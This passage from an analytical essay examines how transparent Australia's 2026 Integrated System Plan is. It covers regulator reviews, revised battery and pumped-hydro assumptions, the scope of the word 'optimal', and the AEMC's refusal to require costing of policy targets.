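The second item is the most serious. AEMO had listed the inputs it had changed, but the regulator's own staff could not trace the results back to them, so a household or local council would have had little chance of doing so. An analyst could have shown how each input affected the results by changing one at a time from its 2024 value to its 2026 value, and publishing the plan's cost and main projects after each change. The order of the changes would influence the effect measured for each input, so the analyst would need to record the order too.

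The third item concerns rejected options. Readers could examine the 23 candidates, but the draft did not make clear which data and groupings AEMO had used to remove the others. If early on AEMO discarded paths with less transmission, for example, even a careful comparison of the remaining candidates would not show what consumers had lost.

The regulator does not judge whether AEMO's assumptions are right, so it could accept a clear explanation of a bad forecast. This limit keeps the regulator from becoming a second planner, but it leaves outsiders to argue about the forecast itself.

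The timing made that harder. People had to comment on the draft by 13 February, almost six weeks before the addendum appeared. AEMO's *Draft 2026 ISP Addendum Consultation* (2026) gave them another three weeks to respond to the new material. But the final plan generally uses information available on 20 April, only five days after the second deadline. Anyone who found a serious problem by reading the addendum had little chance of getting AEMO to rerun its models.

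The 2024 plan went through a similar process. According to AEMO's *Addendum to Draft 2024 ISP*, the regulator found most explanations adequate but wanted a better account of how key inputs contributed to the results. The regulator was still asking for this two years later. The reviews have evidently produced more explanation each time, but AEMO has not yet included enough of it in the first draft.

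### What changed in the final plan

The clearest change between the draft and the final plan was in the forecast for batteries in homes and businesses. The draft put their capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2029–30 and 27 in 2049–50, while the final plan puts it at 12 gigawatts in 2030 and 35 in 2050. The final plan also reports that capacity reached 5 gigawatts in April 2026, more than three years earlier than forecast in the draft.

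AEMO attributes the change to faster take-up under the federal government's Cheaper Home Batteries Program. During the consultation, the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank, had called the draft's battery assumptions "already materially outdated" in its *Draft 2026 ISP Consultation* (2026). IEEFA also warned that planners would normally have fixed such inputs by that stage, but AEMO still changed them.

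These documents do not show how much the regulator's review contributed. The regulator asked AEMO to explain the lower forecast, not to raise it, and AEMO might have responded to the new sales figures without prompting. But publication clearly helped critics, because they could compare the forecast with actual installations and AEMO had to deal with their objections in public.

AEMO revised other assumptions for different reasons:

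- It lowered the cost of pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, from A$6,500 to A$4,400 per kilowatt, after the national cost estimates changed.
- The draft had assumed that coal plants throughout the market would become more flexible. After comments and an audit of power stations, AEMO kept this assumption for New South Wales and Victoria but dropped it for Queensland.
- On the South Australian government's advice, it treated that state's target of 100% net renewable energy by 2027 as permanent, where the draft had applied it only at one point in time.

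The assumed cost of pumped hydro fell by about a third in roughly six months. If a single input can change that much, a difference of 1% or 2% between the total costs of two paths is weak grounds for choosing the cheaper one. AEMO recognises this to some extent, since it may choose a slightly more expensive path if it can show that the path copes better with risk. In 2026, however, it chose the cheapest of 34 shortlisted candidates. It tested that path against slower construction and higher demand, and concluded that the choice held up.

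After all these revisions, AEMO still reached its main conclusion that the cheapest system would rely on renewable energy, with storage, new transmission and gas as a backup. The conclusion may be robust, or the revised assumptions may not be the ones that determine it. A table of switching values would help readers tell which.

### What "optimal" covers

AEMO calls its chosen plan the "optimal development path". The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer group, objected in its *Submission to the AEMO’s Draft 2026 Integrated System Plan* that the process compares only transmission projects, and asked AEMO to call the result an optimal transmission pathway. AEMO kept its original name for the path in the final plan.

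The objection is partly right. AEMO also uses its models to choose large power stations and storage, so "only transmission" understates what they do. But AEMO measures each path's benefit against a future without new transmission, and it does not optimise household investment. It feeds the 35 gigawatts of batteries in homes and businesses into the model as an assumption, so the plan cannot show whether paying more households to install batteries would be cheaper than building a particular line. AEMO's separate tests on household batteries and energy efficiency help, but they do not search for the best combination.

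AEMO discloses all this in the plan, but a reader who sees only the word "optimal" in a news report will not know it, so the scope should be stated next to the word. The one-page card for optimisation tools would list household batteries under "what was left out", with the reason.

The cost of capital, the return that investors expect, deserves equal prominence. For the 2026 plan, AEMO began to use different rates for different types of infrastructure, to reflect their risks. The regulator noted that AEMO had described this change as material to the draft's results. A similar change on the invented island turned the wind farm from the cheapest project into the most expensive.

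### The price of a policy target

In the Australian model, every path that AEMO considers must meet all the government emissions and renewable energy targets on an official list. The Centre for Independent Studies, a think tank, asked for a rule that would require AEMO to model a future without these targets and to publish how much each target adds to the cost of the system.

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules, refused in July 2026. In *Clarifying the treatment of jurisdictional policies and system costs in the ISP* (2026), it reasoned that elected governments set the targets and AEMO should not decide which ones they will miss. It also said that a plan that ignored some targets could delay the power lines needed to meet them. The AEMC added that AEMO can already test what happens if governments meet targets late, and that governments can ask it to test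 particular policies.

This is a reasonable argument against letting AEMO drop targets from the plan, but a less convincing one against publishing their cost, because an analyst can rerun a model without a target and express no view on whether the government will meet it. The flood-defence card showed councillors the cost of their requirement to protect 6,000 people, and they could still keep that requirement.

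The commission had two further objections to publishing the cost of each policy. The work would duplicate governments' own assessments, and AEMO would count only effects on the electricity market, although governments also adopt targets for other reasons. A warning beside the figure could address the second objection, but some readers would surely quote the cost without the warning.

Testing targets one at a time can also hide their cost when they overlap. If a state target and a national target both require the same wind farms, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each appears to cost nothing, but removing both might save billions. Analysts would have to test overlapping targets together as well as separately, and explain any difference in the results.

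Many respondents to the commission wanted more openness about what targets cost, but the vast majority thought the plan was the wrong place for it. The commission supports a proposal for an independent body to compare the cost-effectiveness of emissions policies. Until such a body exists, readers can see which targets constrain the plan but have no routine way to find out what each one costs.

AEMC encouraged AEMO to run more tests of what happens if governments miss near-term targets. AEMC is also reviewing the whole planning framework, and published a discussion paper, *Review of the integrated system plan framework* (2026), two weeks after its refusal. The review may consider whether the later assessment of each transmission project should have to take AEMO's tests into account. A test showing that a line loses most of its value if a target is missed is of little use if the people assessing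 that line can ignore it.
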